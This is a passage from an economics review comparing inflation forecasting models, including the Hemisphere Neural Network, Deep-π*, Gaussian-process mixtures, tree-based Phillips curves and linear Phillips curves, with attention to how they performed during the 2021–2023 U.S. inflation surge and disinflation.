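The model is trained only to make the sum of its blocks' outputs match inflation, so Goulet Coulombe did not have to supply a figure for the output gap. The activity block learns whichever combination of activity series most improves that match. Bargman and colleagues also fitted their index to inflation, but theirs is linear.

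Suppose the blocks output 2.3, 0.4, 0.9 and −0.2 in some quarter. The forecast is their sum, 3.4%, and real activity contributes 0.9 percentage points.

In one version of the model, the activity block alone has more than 500,000 weights and constants, but the data from mid-1961 to the end of 2019 cover only 234 quarters. Goulet Coulombe fitted each network to a random 85% of the quarters and stopped when its errors on the other 15% were smallest. At each step he also switched off a random fifth of the nodes, a technique called dropout. The final forecast is the average of the forecasts from 50 networks, each fitted to a different 85%. For past quarters, he calculated each block's value using only networks that had not been fitted to that quarter.

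### What the data determine and what the modeller decides

If we add 1 to one block in every quarter and subtract 1 from another, the forecasts stay the same, so the data can't determine each block's average level. Goulet Coulombe set the averages of the last three blocks to zero and put the average level of inflation in the long-run block. A contribution of 0.9 from activity then means that activity added 0.9 points more to inflation than in an average quarter. The textbook gap is different because it is zero when unemployment equals the natural rate.

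The data do determine the size and sign of a block's movements, because every block is in percentage points of inflation. They don't separate the movements into a gap and a slope. For that, Goulet Coulombe built a second, factored version:

forecast = trend(t) + a(t) × expectations + b(t) × gap + c(t) × commodity pressure

Small extra blocks estimate a, b and c from the date t alone. A contribution of 0.9 could come from a gap of 3 with a slope of 0.3, a gap of 1.5 with a slope of 0.6, or a gap of −3 with a slope of −0.3. The network takes the absolute value of each slope, which rules out the third case, and Goulet Coulombe fixes the scale by giving the gap the same standard deviation as the Congressional Budget Office's output gap. Because this makes the two gaps vary by the same amount, only their timing and shape are worth comparing.

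The rule on slopes ensures that a positive gap raises the inflation forecast, but not that a positive gap means a busy economy. If inflation had usually been low when vacancies were high, the network would produce a positive gap when vacancies were low, and the modeller would have to notice that this made no economic sense.

The structure also prevents the network from fitting interactions between series in different blocks, which excludes 2,340 of the 5,253 possible pairs among the 103 series. This removes many opportunities to fit noise, but some of the excluded interactions may be real. Benigno and Eggertsson found that supply shocks raised inflation more when workers were scarce. In HNN, however, a given rise in oil prices adds the same amount to the forecast whatever the state of the labour market in that quarter.

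### Forecasts from 2008 to 2021

Goulet Coulombe tested HNN on forecasts from early 2008 to the third quarter of 2021, with an expanding window that started in 1961. The targets were CPI and core CPI inflation in the next quarter and average CPI inflation over the next four. Unlike the tests in the previous section, this one included several Phillips curves:

- a linear curve with two lags of inflation and the Congressional Budget Office's output gap, in its latest revised form, fitted to the most recent 15 years;
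- the same curve with oil prices and survey expectations added;
- a model by Chan, Koop and Potter in which the natural rate of unemployment and the slope drift over time.

The other benchmarks were an autoregression with four lags, average inflation over the past year and over the past ten years, a random forest, and a general-purpose network with the same data and settings as HNN.

With 2020 excluded, both versions of HNN had RMSEs about 10–25% lower than the autoregression's. The closest competitors were the ten-year average, the linear curve with oil prices and surveys, and sometimes the random forest. For inflation over the next four quarters, the ten-year average was nearly as accurate as HNN. Inflation was low and stable for most of this period, which favours a forecast that hardly changes, but such a forecast can't predict a surge.

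Leaving out 2020 makes a big difference to the results. HNN forecast a sharp fall in prices for the second half of that year, because its activity series had collapsed and none of them showed that governments had closed businesses and were supporting incomes. For the four-quarter forecasts, Goulet Coulombe also left out the first half of 2021, since the models had made those forecasts at the bottom of the slump. Only the last part of the period therefore tests these forecasts against the inflation surge.

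He defends the exclusion with a further block, which estimates the typical size of the forecast error, s, in each quarter. Training then minimises the sum over all quarters of

error² / s + s

If the error is 3, this equals 10 when s is 1, 6 when s is 3, and 10 again when s is 9. The best value of s is the size of the error, so across many quarters the block estimates how large errors tend to be under given conditions. Fitted to data up to 2019, it gave far larger values of s for the third and fourth quarters of 2020 than for any quarter of the 1970s. These values fell again in early 2021, when the whole range within one s of the forecast was above 2%.

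A forecaster using this version could have discarded the 2020 forecasts at the time, without knowing how wrong they were. That is a fair reason to exclude them. But Goulet Coulombe designed the block after 2020, and he did not apply a similar rule to the other models. Such a rule might have removed some of their bad quarters too.

Fals and Tatarinovs (2024) later applied HNN to the euro area and reported lower RMSEs than a linear regression and a standard time-series model.

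### A different output gap

HNN's output gap moves differently from the Congressional Budget Office's official one. After the 2008 recession, the official gap took most of a decade to close, while HNN's had nearly closed by 2011 and then stayed slightly negative until about 2018. This difference helps explain why linear Phillips curves wrongly forecast a long period of very low inflation after 2008. In 2021 the official gap was negative, while HNN's was well above zero for most of the year.

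To find out why, Goulet Coulombe shuffled the values of one series at a time and measured how much HNN's gap changed. The most influential series were weekly hours in manufacturing and an index of job vacancies. GDP and the unemployment rate hardly mattered. Adding the official output gap and a standard unemployment gap to the activity block also barely changed HNN's gap.

In a 2022 policy brief, Goulet Coulombe notes that vacancies and unemployment often carry the same information, as in the 1990s, but diverged sharply after 2020. Benigno and Eggertsson, and Michaillat and Saez, reached similar conclusions about vacancies with much simpler equations. The choice of series is only part of the explanation, though, because most linear summaries of the same activity data showed no overheating in 2021 or only a brief episode. The one that showed a widening gap weighted each series based on its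 importance in HNN.

HNN also gives real activity a larger role in inflation than linear curves do, especially in the 1970s and 1980s. In the linear curve with the official gap, activity contributes almost nothing from the early 1990s to the 2008 recession. HNN's slope declined from about 1980, as in other studies, but rose slightly after 2008 instead of falling further. For core inflation, the slope hardly recovered. Goulet Coulombe concludes that there is a measure of slack with an "appreciable and mostly stable" effect on inflation over four decades.

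The comparison favours HNN because its gap was trained to explain inflation, while the Congressional Budget Office's was not. If an activity series rose before inflation by coincidence, HNN would also estimate a larger contribution from activity. Networks fitted to data ending in different years, some as early as 2000, produced similar gaps, which makes overfitting less likely.

A stable gap doesn't necessarily measure unused capacity, though. When Goulet Coulombe used the same activity data to predict the Federal Reserve's interest rate instead of inflation, the resulting gap looked much more like the conventional one, with a slow recovery after 2008. HNN's gap is the summary of economic activity that best predicts inflation. That makes it useful to a forecaster, but a central bank may not be able to use it to judge how much the economy can produce.

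### What HNN's forecasts for 2021 show

With weights estimated on data up to 2019, HNN forecast annualised inflation above 4.5% from the last quarter of 2020 onwards. The neural networks forecast average inflation over four quarters of around 4% for late 2020 to the third quarter of 2021. The linear Phillips curve with oil prices and surveys forecast about 2.5%, and the model by Chan, Koop and Potter forecast less than 2%.

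Goulet Coulombe dated the first draft October 2021, when the jump in inflation was already well known. He estimated the weights on data from before 2021, but he chose the grouping of the series, the size of the blocks and the results to report later. A researcher whose first design had forecast 2% for 2021 would probably have kept working on it. The forecasts for 2021 are therefore weaker evidence than forecasts published in 2020 would have been, though nothing suggests that he tuned the model to that year, and most of his series come from a standard database.

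His policy brief contains one forecast made after the design was public. For the third quarter of 2022, the factored version predicted 5.5% inflation, about a point above the median professional forecast, and the plain version predicted a much higher figure. The CPI rose at an annual rate of roughly 5.5% that quarter, so the factored version was almost exactly right and the plain version was too high, but this is only one quarter.

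HNN's explanation of the surge is less clear than its forecasts. The abstract of the published version (Goulet Coulombe, 2025) attributes the upswing to a large positive output gap. But in the working paper's breakdown of early 2021, real activity gave a modest push at first, and then the short-run expectations block, which had contributed little since the early 1980s, made a much larger contribution.

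That block contains many producer prices as well as surveys of expectations. The survey of households was its most important series, but the overall producer price index and the price of crude materials also ranked high. Both had accelerated at record rates in the third quarter of 2020, and Goulet Coulombe thinks this probably caused the block's jump. When he removed most of the price series and kept the surveys and past inflation, the block no longer reproduced its peak in the second quarter of 2021.

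Part of HNN's expectations component therefore seems to reflect rising production costs. If Goulet Coulombe had put producer prices in the commodity block, HNN would have made much the same forecast but attributed it to a supply shock. So its results can't settle the dispute between economists who blame the surge on a labour shortage and those who blame supply disruptions and expectations.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. It fell below zero in the second quarter of 2021 when the target was next quarter's CPI inflation, but stayed well above zero when the target was core inflation or average inflation over four quarters.

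### Forecasting unemployment as well

Other researchers have imposed less structure. Montes-Galdón uses a neural network to estimate only trend inflation. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Model for Inflation Forecasting* (Proner, 2023) introduces the Dynamic Phillips Curve Neural Network, which forecasts inflation and the change in the unemployment rate together.

The network reads 122 FRED-MD series through shared LSTM layers, then splits into two branches, one for each forecast. Training minimises the sum of the squared errors of both:

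Σ (inflation error)² + Σ (unemployment error)²

The shared layers have to produce a summary of the economy that helps forecast both inflation and unemployment. Many summaries fit past inflation by chance, but fewer also fit unemployment, so the second target regularises the model. The strength of this effect depends on units, since doubling the scale of the unemployment figures would quadruple the weight on their errors.

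Proner forecast monthly CPI inflation for 1990–2020. The table shows the RMSE of the forecasts divided by that of a random walk, using the one-month random walk for single months and the twelve-month random walk for the total.

| Model | 1 month ahead | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead | Total over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.41 |
| Random forest | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
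| Three-layer LSTM, inflation only | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Joint network, three shared layers | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

The joint network's RMSE was 1–4% lower than the random forest's for single months and 20% lower for the twelve-month total, where the difference was significant in a Diebold–Mariano test. The three-layer LSTM and the elastic net were both slightly better than the joint network one month ahead, although Proner writes that it beat every competitor at every horizon.

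The LSTMs have a similar layout to the joint network but forecast only inflation, so comparing them shows what the second target adds. For the twelve-month total, the joint network's RMSE was 10% lower than that of the best LSTM with three layers or fewer, but the difference was not significant. The joint network was significantly more accurate than the four-layer LSTM. The second target's clearest benefit was stability. One LSTM's error two months ahead was 4.5 times the random walk's, while no joint network's error in any single month was more than 0.82 times the random walk's. The LSTMs' erratic results suggest that the random starting weights mattered a great deal, so part of the joint network's advantage may be luck.

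The joint network resembles a Phillips curve only loosely. It has no unemployment gap and no slope, so it can't show what slack contributes to a forecast. Proner did not include a Phillips curve among the benchmarks, and the test period ends just before the inflation surge.

### Starting from a straight line

A modeller can also impose structure through the shape of the relationship. In *Forecasting US Inflation Using Bayesian Nonparametric Models*, Clark, Huber and colleagues (2022, published 2024) combine a very flexible model with an ordinary linear equation and estimate the mix from the data.

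The flexible part is a Gaussian process. Like kernel ridge regression, it forecasts from similar past quarters, and it also gives a range of probable outcomes. On average, the combined fit is

(1 − ω) × flexible fit + ω × linear fit, where ω = 1 / (1 + τ²)

The method estimates τ² along with its other parameters. If the flexible part gives 5% and the linear part gives 3%, the result is 4% when τ² is 1 and 3.4% when τ² is 0.25. The linear part matters most when conditions are unlike anything in the data. The flexible part then has no similar quarters to draw on and moves back towards a fixed default, while the linear part continues in the same direction.

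Clark and colleagues forecast CPI inflation for 1980–2021 with two data sets, of 29 and 169 series, that include unemployment, wages, producer prices and interest rates. The large linear model uses six indexes that summarise its series. The table shows RMSE ratios to UC-SV, calculated from the mean squared error ratios that Clark and colleagues report for models with a constant error variance.

| Series | Equation | 1 quarter, 1980–2021 | 4 quarters, 1980–2021 | 4 quarters, 2020–2021 only |
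|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | Linear | 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.14 |
| 29 | Gaussian process | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| 29 | Mixture of the two | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 169 | Linear, six indexes | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 169 | Gaussian process | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.83 |
| 169 | Mixture of the two | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.86 |

With 29 series, the flexible model was clearly better than the linear model four quarters ahead. But the linear model did almost as well with 169 series, so adding more series can provide much of the benefit of nonlinearity. Mixing the linear model into the flexible one did not consistently improve the forecasts, although the mixture was never worse than UC-SV in this table. The figures for 2020–2021 cover only seven quarters.

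Clark and colleagues also tested how well the models measured the risk of unusually high or low inflation. Suppose a model sets 4% as the level that inflation has a 5% chance of exceeding. The score gives a penalty of 0.95 for each percentage point by which inflation exceeds 4% and 0.05 for each point by which it falls short. The penalty is 1.9 if inflation is 6% and 0.1 if it is 2%. Setting the level too low leads to a large penalty when inflation surges, while setting it too high adds a little to the penalty every quarter.

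For the risk of low inflation one quarter ahead, the flexible models with 29 series scored 10–20% better than UC-SV. For the risk of high inflation, they were mostly 10–20% worse, and up to 40% worse four quarters ahead. Clark and colleagues suggest that this may be because inflation was low and stable for much of the period. The flexible models did better on high inflation in 2011–2021, which includes the start of the surge.

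### Trees for an oil shortage

In the tree-based Phillips curves that Baumeister and colleagues built for their oil-shortage scenario, the structure lies in the choice of predictors. At each horizon, the models for energy, food and core PCE inflation forecast the twelve-month rate from the same short list of inputs:

- the component's own current inflation rate;
- the output gap;
- households' expected inflation over the next year;
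- a measure of stress in credit markets;
- indexes of geopolitical risk and consumer sentiment;
- the twelve-month change in the real oil price up to the month being forecast.

The first three inputs and the oil price are the usual terms of a Phillips curve. The forecast of headline inflation is the average of the three components' forecasts, weighted by their shares of spending. The trees let the effect of oil depend on the output gap or on current inflation, which HNN doesn't allow. But because the effects no longer add up separately, the model doesn't divide a forecast into contributions from each input. An economist can still change the assumed path of oil prices and compare the forecasts.

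A forecaster would first have to predict the oil price, because the model uses its value in the target month. Baumeister and colleagues took it from a separate oil-market model, with information only up to February 2026. Under their scenario, core PCE inflation averages about 3.8% in February 2027. Headline inflation has a 99% probability of being above 3% in that month and a 46% probability a year later. Surveys of forecasters shortly before the war centred on about 2.5% for both 2026 and 2027.

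Events have partly followed the scenario, which was deliberately severe and not a forecast. It implied an oil price of $140 a barrel for October 2026, and the actual price was $125. Headline PCE inflation was 3.8% that month, and the scenario had it rising from 3% to about 4% over the year.

### How far to trust the labels

A general-purpose network can fit everything HNN can fit and more, so comparing their forecasts shows whether HNN's restrictions reduce accuracy. If interactions between blocks were important, the general-purpose network should forecast better, at least with enough data. In Goulet Coulombe's test it forecast worse, and its forecasts for 2021 swung between too high and too low. With about sixty years of quarterly data, the restrictions seem to remove more noise than useful information.

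Better forecasts don't prove that the labels on the blocks are right. Suppose a burst of demand raises inflation by 2 points and shows up equally in every activity series and every series in the short-run expectations block. Any division of the 2 points between the two blocks then gives the same forecast. Training still produces one particular division, which depends on how the modeller scaled the inputs. For a linear version of the network with a ridge penalty, which works much like early stopping, it is:

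| Scaling of the inputs | Real activity (72 series) | Short-run expectations (27 series) |
|---|---|---|
| Every series counts equally | 1.45 points | 0.55 points |
| Every block counts equally | 1 point | 1 point |

Goulet Coulombe scaled the plain version the first way. He scaled the factored version the second way, to stop the largest group from dominating. Both scalings give identical forecast errors in this example, so we can't tell which is right by comparing their accuracy.

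The same problem appeared when he added one block for foreign output and another for all the remaining series in the database. The contributions of activity and expectations kept much the same shape over time but became smaller, especially in the 1970s. HNN is therefore more reliable on the timing of the gap's movements than on the gap's share of inflation.

The breakdown still helps show why a forecast went wrong. HNN's forecast of falling prices in 2020 came entirely from the activity block. An economist who knew that governments had ordered businesses to close could have discounted that block and kept the others, which isn't possible with a general-purpose network that produces only a single number.

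The best way to check the labels is to compare the blocks with data that Goulet Coulombe did not use as inputs. If the short-run expectations block measures expectations, it should move with surveys of firms. If it mostly reflects costs, it should follow suppliers' prices and delivery times more closely. The activity block should be high when many firms report that they can't fill jobs or meet orders.

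## Which models coped with the 2021–2023 inflation surge?

Twelve-month CPI inflation rose from 1.3% in December 2020 to 2.6% in March 2021 and peaked at about 9% in June 2022. It then fell to 6.5% by December 2022 and 3.2% by July 2023, while unemployment stayed below 4%. Both the rise and the fall are hard to forecast with a model fitted to recent decades. From 1991 to 2020 the twelve-month rate never went above 6%, so the data include no comparable surge. The last comparable fall, in the early 1980s, came with a deep recession.

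### Forecasts made in 2021

Professional forecasters missed the rise almost completely. Montes-Galdón reports that in the first quarter of 2021 the median forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters was 2.2% inflation over the next twelve months (2.0% in the November version of the paper), but actual inflation was 7.3%. In the third quarter the median forecast was only 2.8%, and actual inflation was 8.1%.

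*Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) compares several institutions' forecasts with the 6.9% rise in the CPI during 2021. Over the year, the Congressional Budget Office's forecasts averaged 2.7%, the Blue Chip survey's 3.4% and the Survey of Professional Forecasters' 3.9%. Even the Cleveland Fed's nowcast, which uses daily oil prices, averaged only 4.5%.

These averages probably exaggerate the miss. In December 2021 the Blue Chip forecast was 4.6%, and its ten highest and ten lowest forecasters were only 0.2 points apart, although prices had already risen by more than 4.6% since January. The panel was probably forecasting the rise in the average price level from 2020 to 2021, which was 4.7%. Montes-Galdón's comparison is cleaner because he matches each survey with the twelve months it covers.

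Stevanović blames the data that forecasters fitted their models to, more than the form of the models. He took a simple equation that forecasts inflation from the previous month's inflation and the previous month's forecast error, and used it in three ways to forecast all of 2021 from December 2020:

- Fitted to the full history, the equation forecast about 3.5% throughout the year.
- Fitted only to 1973–1980, the same equation came much closer to actual inflation.
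- With the full-history coefficients, but with the errors it had made in 1978–1979 added to its forecasts, it gave an average of 6.83%, against an actual 6.93%.

Another version, which gave more weight to past months with similar oil price growth, also did well. The same corrections improved forecasts of eight other US price indices.

The weak point is the choice of the 1970s as the model for 2021. Stevanović argues that a forecaster could have made it in December 2020, when supply chains were under unprecedented pressure, commodity prices were rising and monetary policy was loose. But commodity prices were also rising and policy was loose in 2010 and 2011, and inflation then peaked below 4%. A forecaster who had added the errors of 1978–1979 then would have forecast far too much inflation. The test also stops in December 2021, so it doesn't show how long an equation fitted to the 1970s would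 have kept forecasting high inflation once inflation slowed.

Household surveys also support the argument about data. In the New York Fed's survey for February 2021, the median respondent over 60 expected inflation of 4.0% over the next year, compared with 3.0% for those under 40. By the middle of the year the older group expected nearly 6%, while the younger group still expected less than 5%. Older people had lived through the high inflation of the 1970s, but they had also expected about half a point more inflation than the young before 2020, so part of the difference is a lasting tendency that happened to be right in 2021.

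### Forests and boosted trees

Naghi, O'Neill and Zaharieva (2024), in *The benefits of forecasting inflation with machine learning*, repeated the comparison in which Medeiros and colleagues had found the random forest the most accurate of 21 methods. They confirmed the result for 1990–2015, then added more methods, extended the US data to October 2022 and included Canadian and UK data. In this wider test, other methods matched the forest and often beat it. The forest's forecasts for 2020–2022 were disappointing, and a stochastic volatility model and some versions of gradient boosting were more accurate.

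*The Benefits of Forecasting Inflation with Machine Learning* draws its evidence on the surge almost entirely from the United States. According to its README for data and replication, the UK data cover 283 months and end in July 2021, when UK inflation had hardly begun to rise, and the Canadian data cover 494 months and end in February 2022. Even the US data end in October 2022, four months after the peak. The year-ahead forecast for that month was made in October 2021, so at that horizon the comparison tests the rise in inflation but not the fall. The US data are also revised figures, as they stood in March 2023.

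The forest's failure during the rise is expected, because it averages past outcomes and can't extrapolate beyond them. The rolling windows Naghi and colleagues used may have made this worse. If these were 40 years long, like the one Medeiros and colleagues used for 2001–2015, the window for a forecast made in early 2021 would start in 1981 and exclude nearly all the high inflation of the 1970s.

Near the peak, the random forest in Agyekum and Obese's test was also less accurate than three other models. The table shows the four models' forecasts of twelve-month inflation in June 2022, made with March data. The actual rate was 8.98%.

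| Model | Forecast (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk (current twelve-month rate) | 8.56 | 0.42 |
| Phillips curve | 8.24 | 0.74 |
| Gradient boosting | 7.91 | 1.07 |
| Random forest | 7.29 | 1.69 |

The models' ranking depends on how strongly each one pulls its forecast back towards the inflation rates that were normal in its data. While inflation is rising, the model with the weakest pull forecasts best. Once inflation starts to fall, a strong pull helps, so a ranking from one month near the peak doesn't show which model is better.

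This also helps explain why a stochastic volatility model did well in 2020–2022, since UC-SV's trend moves faster after a run of surprises. The trend can move too far, though. When Montes-Galdón estimated UC-SV each month on the data up to that month, the trend reached 10.7% in March 2022. Estimated on data to the end of 2025, the trend peaks at 7.3%.

### A trend that follows the economy

UC-SV's trend moves only in response to past inflation. Montes-Galdón's Deep-π* instead lets 122 FRED-MD series move the trend, through a neural network. It has two equations:

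inflation = weighted sum of recent inflation + (1 − sum of the weights) × trend + error

trend = 0.995 × last month's trend + 0.005 × τ

Here τ is the network's output for the month, the level towards which economic conditions are pulling the trend. If the trend is 2% and τ is 42%, the trend rises by 0.005 × 40, or 0.2 points, to 2.2%. So τ swings far more widely than inflation does, and the trend changes slowly because it averages many months of τ. Montes-Galdón also caps τ so that a few extreme months at the end of the data can't move the trend far.

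He trained the model in two ways. One version minimises the errors in explaining the current month's inflation and gives what he calls the current trend. The other minimises the errors in forecasting inflation over the next twelve months and gives the forward-looking trend. He tried two network designs for each. An encoder condenses only the current month's indicators, step by step, into a single number. An attention network first averages the indicators over past months, giving more weight to recent months and to months with similar conditions, and then condenses the averages in the same way. In practice its memory is short, because the weight on a past month halves every two or three months.

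Shapley values for groups of series show what moved the trends. Employment, a group that includes payrolls, unemployment and job vacancies, accounts for 41–52% of the current trend's rise between January 2019 and its peak. For the forward-looking trend, the two designs disagree:

| Contribution to the rise of the forward-looking trend (points) | Encoder | Attention network |
|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 1.95 | 0.66 |
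| Employment | 1.73 | 0.81 |
| Money and credit | 0.66 | 2.78 |
| Interest and exchange rates | 0.78 | 1.30 |
| Prices | 0.38 | −0.07 |
| Total, including smaller groups | 4.91 | 5.56 |

Money and bank credit surged in the spring of 2020, when inflation was low. The encoder uses each month's indicators once, so the surge affects its τ only in the months when it happened. The attention network keeps the surge in its average for several more months, and about half of the contribution from money and credit comes from those past months. Economists who think money drives inflation with a lag could cite the attention network, while those who blame an overheated economy could cite the encoder. Montes-Galdón found no significant difference between the two networks' forecasts, so accuracy is not a basis for choosing between them.

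The price variables, which include oil, commodities and producer prices, contributed at most 0.7 points to the rise of either trend. In the Hemisphere Neural Network, a block with many producer prices contributed heavily to the forecast in early 2021. The two findings needn't conflict. Deep-π* separates the trend from the rest of inflation, so a jump in energy prices can affect its forecast through recent inflation without moving the trend.

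The evidence for nonlinearity is moderate. When Montes-Galdón replaced the network with a linear layer, the trend followed the same path but was about twice as volatile from month to month, and the model's probabilities for future inflation were less accurate. In three of the four estimates, the large labour market movements in 2020 and 2021 raised the trend more than a linear equation would imply.

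### Thirty-six forecasts

Estimated on data up to the end of 2025, the forward-looking trend peaks in March 2021, more than a year before inflation did. That lead is visible only in hindsight, because Montes-Galdón fitted each month's trend to inflation over the following year. To see what a forecaster could have known, he re-estimated the model every month from December 2020 to November 2023, using only observations up to that month. The forward-looking trend then peaked at 10.7% in June 2022, the same month that twelve-month inflation peaked.

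The estimated trend still gave an early warning. In December 2020, when twelve-month inflation was 1.3%, it was already 4.3% with the encoder and 3.9% with the attention network.

Montes-Galdón compared the model's forecasts with those of three benchmarks, none of which is a Phillips curve: an autoregression with twelve lags, UC-SV, and a random walk that carries forward average inflation over the last twelve months. The table shows the range of RMSE ratios across the two trends and the two networks.

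| Deep-π* relative to | One month ahead | Average over the next twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 0.96–1.00 | 1.04–1.07 |
| UC-SV | 0.91–0.95 | 0.82–0.85 |
| Random walk | 0.88–0.92 | 0.74–0.76 |

At the twelve-month horizon, Deep-π*'s errors were 15–18% smaller than UC-SV's but 4–7% larger than the autoregression's. Without the autoregression as a benchmark, Deep-π* would have looked like a clear success. The difference from the autoregression is not significant, and the other results are also only indicative, because the 36 year-ahead forecasts overlap and cover about four separate years.

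The forward-looking trend did better on probability forecasts. Montes-Galdón scored each model by the logarithm of the probability density it had assigned to the actual inflation rate. Over the twelve-month horizon, the forward-looking trend's average score was 0.11–0.13 higher than the autoregression's, so its density on the actual outcome was typically 12–14% higher. This gain isn't statistically significant either.

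The test favours the model in two ways. It uses the September 2026 vintage for every date, so the indicators include later revisions. Montes-Galdón also designed the model after the surge, and at least one of his decisions affected its forward-looking trend. For the last months of each data set, he trained the trend on whatever part of the following year was available. If he had waited for all twelve months, the trend would have risen later in 2021 and stayed high for longer in 2022.

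### The rise and the fall

Montes-Galdón also compared the model with the twelve quarterly rounds of the Survey of Professional Forecasters from 2021 to 2023. The next table divides the forecasts by date into the rise (first quarter of 2021 to second quarter of 2022) and the fall (third quarter of 2022 to fourth quarter of 2023). All are forecasts of average inflation over the next twelve months, and a positive average error means that the forecasts were too low.

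| Forecast | Average error, rise | RMSE, rise | Average error, fall | RMSE, fall | RMSE, 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional forecasters | 3.9 | 4.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| Deep-π*, encoder | 0.0 | 2.3 | −1.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Deep-π*, attention network | 0.5 | 2.2 | −1.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Autoregression | 1.5 | 2.5 | −1.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| UC-SV | 1.2 | 2.8 | −1.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Random walk | 1.7 | 3.5 | −2.5 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

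The rows for Deep-π* use the forward-looking trend. Deep-π*'s RMSE was about half that of the professional forecasters while inflation was rising, but more than four times as large while inflation was falling.

The professionals' success in the fall looks less impressive beside the actual inflation figures. On the Bureau of Labor Statistics' index, inflation averaged about 7% over the years they forecast during the rise and about 3% over those they forecast during the fall. Given the average errors in the table, their forecasts averaged a little over 3% in both halves. A constant forecast of 3% would have had an RMSE of a little over 4 points in the rise and about 0.3 in the fall, much the same as theirs. Throughout the episode they expected inflation to return to normal fairly soon, which was badly wrong in 2021 and right from the middle of 2022.

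They may still have had good reasons in 2022, when they could take into account the Federal Reserve's rapid interest rate increases and the recovery of supply chains. But a forecast that hardly changes will eventually be right after any surge that ends, so the fall in inflation alone is weak evidence of skill.

The Deep-π* encoder's near-zero average error during the rise is also misleading, because large errors in both directions cancelled out. In the first quarter of 2021 it forecast 3.8%, 3.5 points too low, and in the third quarter 7.5%, 0.6 points too low. For the six errors to average zero, the other four forecasts must have been about a point too high on average.

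Two other studies report that machine learning did well as inflation rose. In Clark and colleagues' test on core CPI inflation, most of the models beat UC-SV in the pandemic quarters, although their advantage over the whole period from 1980 was smaller for core than for headline inflation. *Using deep (machine) learning to forecast US inflation in the COVID‐19 era* (Stoneman and Duca, 2024) trained a recurrent network on 60 years of quarterly data. The network forecast core PCE inflation more accurately than the Survey of Professional Forecasters and projected a spike like the one in 2021–2022. The paper came out after the spike, so this is weaker evidence than a forecast made in 2020. Beating the professionals during the rise was also not hard, since every model in the table above did so, including the random walk.

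### Phillips curves in the disinflation

Linear Phillips curves also missed the rise. In Goulet Coulombe's test, they forecast much lower inflation for 2021 than the Hemisphere Neural Network did. Some economists responded by replacing unemployment with vacancies in the curve, and in 2022 these versions implied that inflation would stay high unless the labour market weakened a lot. Many economists concluded that only a large rise in unemployment would bring inflation down.

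In *Misled by the Phillips Curve*, Mui (2023) checked two of these predictions against what happened. Mui works for Employ America, a research group that had long criticised both the vacancy measure and the Phillips curve, but his checks are easy to repeat.

Alex Domash and Lawrence Summers made the first prediction with a Phillips curve for wages, which forecasts wage growth from labour-market tightness over the previous year and a weighted average of the last three years' inflation. The curve forecast faster wage growth for the rest of 2022 even if inflation fell to 4.5% and vacancies fell to one per jobseeker by December. Inflation was still 6.5% that December and vacancies averaged 1.84 per jobseeker in the second half of the year, which should have made wage growth even faster than in that scenario, but wage growth fell.

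Mui traces the error partly to the three-year average that stands in for expected inflation. Suppose inflation is 2%, 1% and 7% in three successive years, then falls to 4.5%. With equal weights, the average rises from 3.3% to 4.2% because the 4.5% replaces the 2%. Expected inflation therefore rises in the equation while actual inflation is falling, and the equation keeps forecasting strong wage growth as long as the 7% stays in the average.

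Laurence Ball, Daniel Leigh and Prachi Mishra made the second prediction with a curve for median CPI inflation, the price change of the item in the middle when all items are ranked by how much their prices rose. Their equation has three parts:

median inflation = long-run expected inflation + f(tightness) + g(headline shocks)

Tightness is vacancies per jobseeker, averaged over twelve months. Headline shocks are the gap between headline and median inflation, which captures jumps in items such as energy. Both f and g are cubic, so they can curve in the way Benigno and Eggertsson describe. Expected inflation comes from the professional forecasters' ten-year forecasts.

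Mui fitted the equation to data up to September 2022, then gave it the actual values of all three inputs for the next ten months, so any errors come from the equation itself. It predicted median inflation of 5.75–7% at an annual rate for March to July 2023, but the actual rate was below 5%. Its predictions were more than 1.5 percentage points too high in six of the ten months. Five of its six largest errors in the 462 months since 1985 came after September 2022.

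Each part of the equation contributed to the forecast error. Vacancies per jobseeker had begun to fall, but their twelve-month average was about the same in July 2023 as a year earlier. Headline shocks turned negative in mid-2022, but in past data the curve g is almost flat between −2 and 1 points, so the change had little effect on the forecast. Long-run expectations had hardly risen, so their return to normal took only about half a point off the forecast.

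Mui also replaced the long-run expectations with households' year-ahead expectations from the University of Michigan survey, but the errors got worse and the equation implied inflation of 7–10%. This is some evidence against the view that household expectations explain the whole episode, but it doesn't refute it. Stevanović cites a 2026 study by Reis in which a Phillips curve with household expectations predicts inflation in 2021–2024 well. The flat curve of Beaudry, Hou and Portier gives little weight to the labour market, while Mui's version combines household expectations with a strong effect of vacancies. If either household expectations or vacancies can account for the rise alone, a curve with both will forecast too much inflation as long as both stay high.

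The failure in 2022–2023 also doesn't prove that slack has no effect on inflation. Supply chains recovered during those months, and a Phillips curve has a term for such shocks. But the measured shocks, at least in Ball, Leigh and Mishra's version, did not capture the recovery.

Deep-π*, although far more flexible, made a very similar error. In the data up to mid-2022, a tightening labour market had come just before rising inflation, and the network fitted that pattern closely. When the trend peaked in June 2022, employment series accounted for 5.6 points of its 8.6-point rise since January 2019 with the encoder, and 5.0 of 8.9 points with the attention network. The labour market was still tight in the third quarter of 2022, so the model forecast inflation of about 8% over the next year, but actual inflation was a little over 3%. That one forecast accounts for about four fifths of the encoder's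 total squared error while inflation was falling.

Monthly re-estimation then corrected the model. As inflation slowed while vacancies stayed high, the fitted effect of the labour market shrank. By June 2023 the employment contribution had dropped to 2.1 points with the encoder and to almost nothing with the attention network. The forecasts came down over three quarters, after inflation had already fallen. In Mui's test, the coefficients of the Ball, Leigh and Mishra curve were fixed at their September 2022 values, so the curve could not adjust in this way. Monthly refitting might also have corrected it, but a cubic equation fitted to decades of data would change slowly with only a few new months added.

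### A model for both halves

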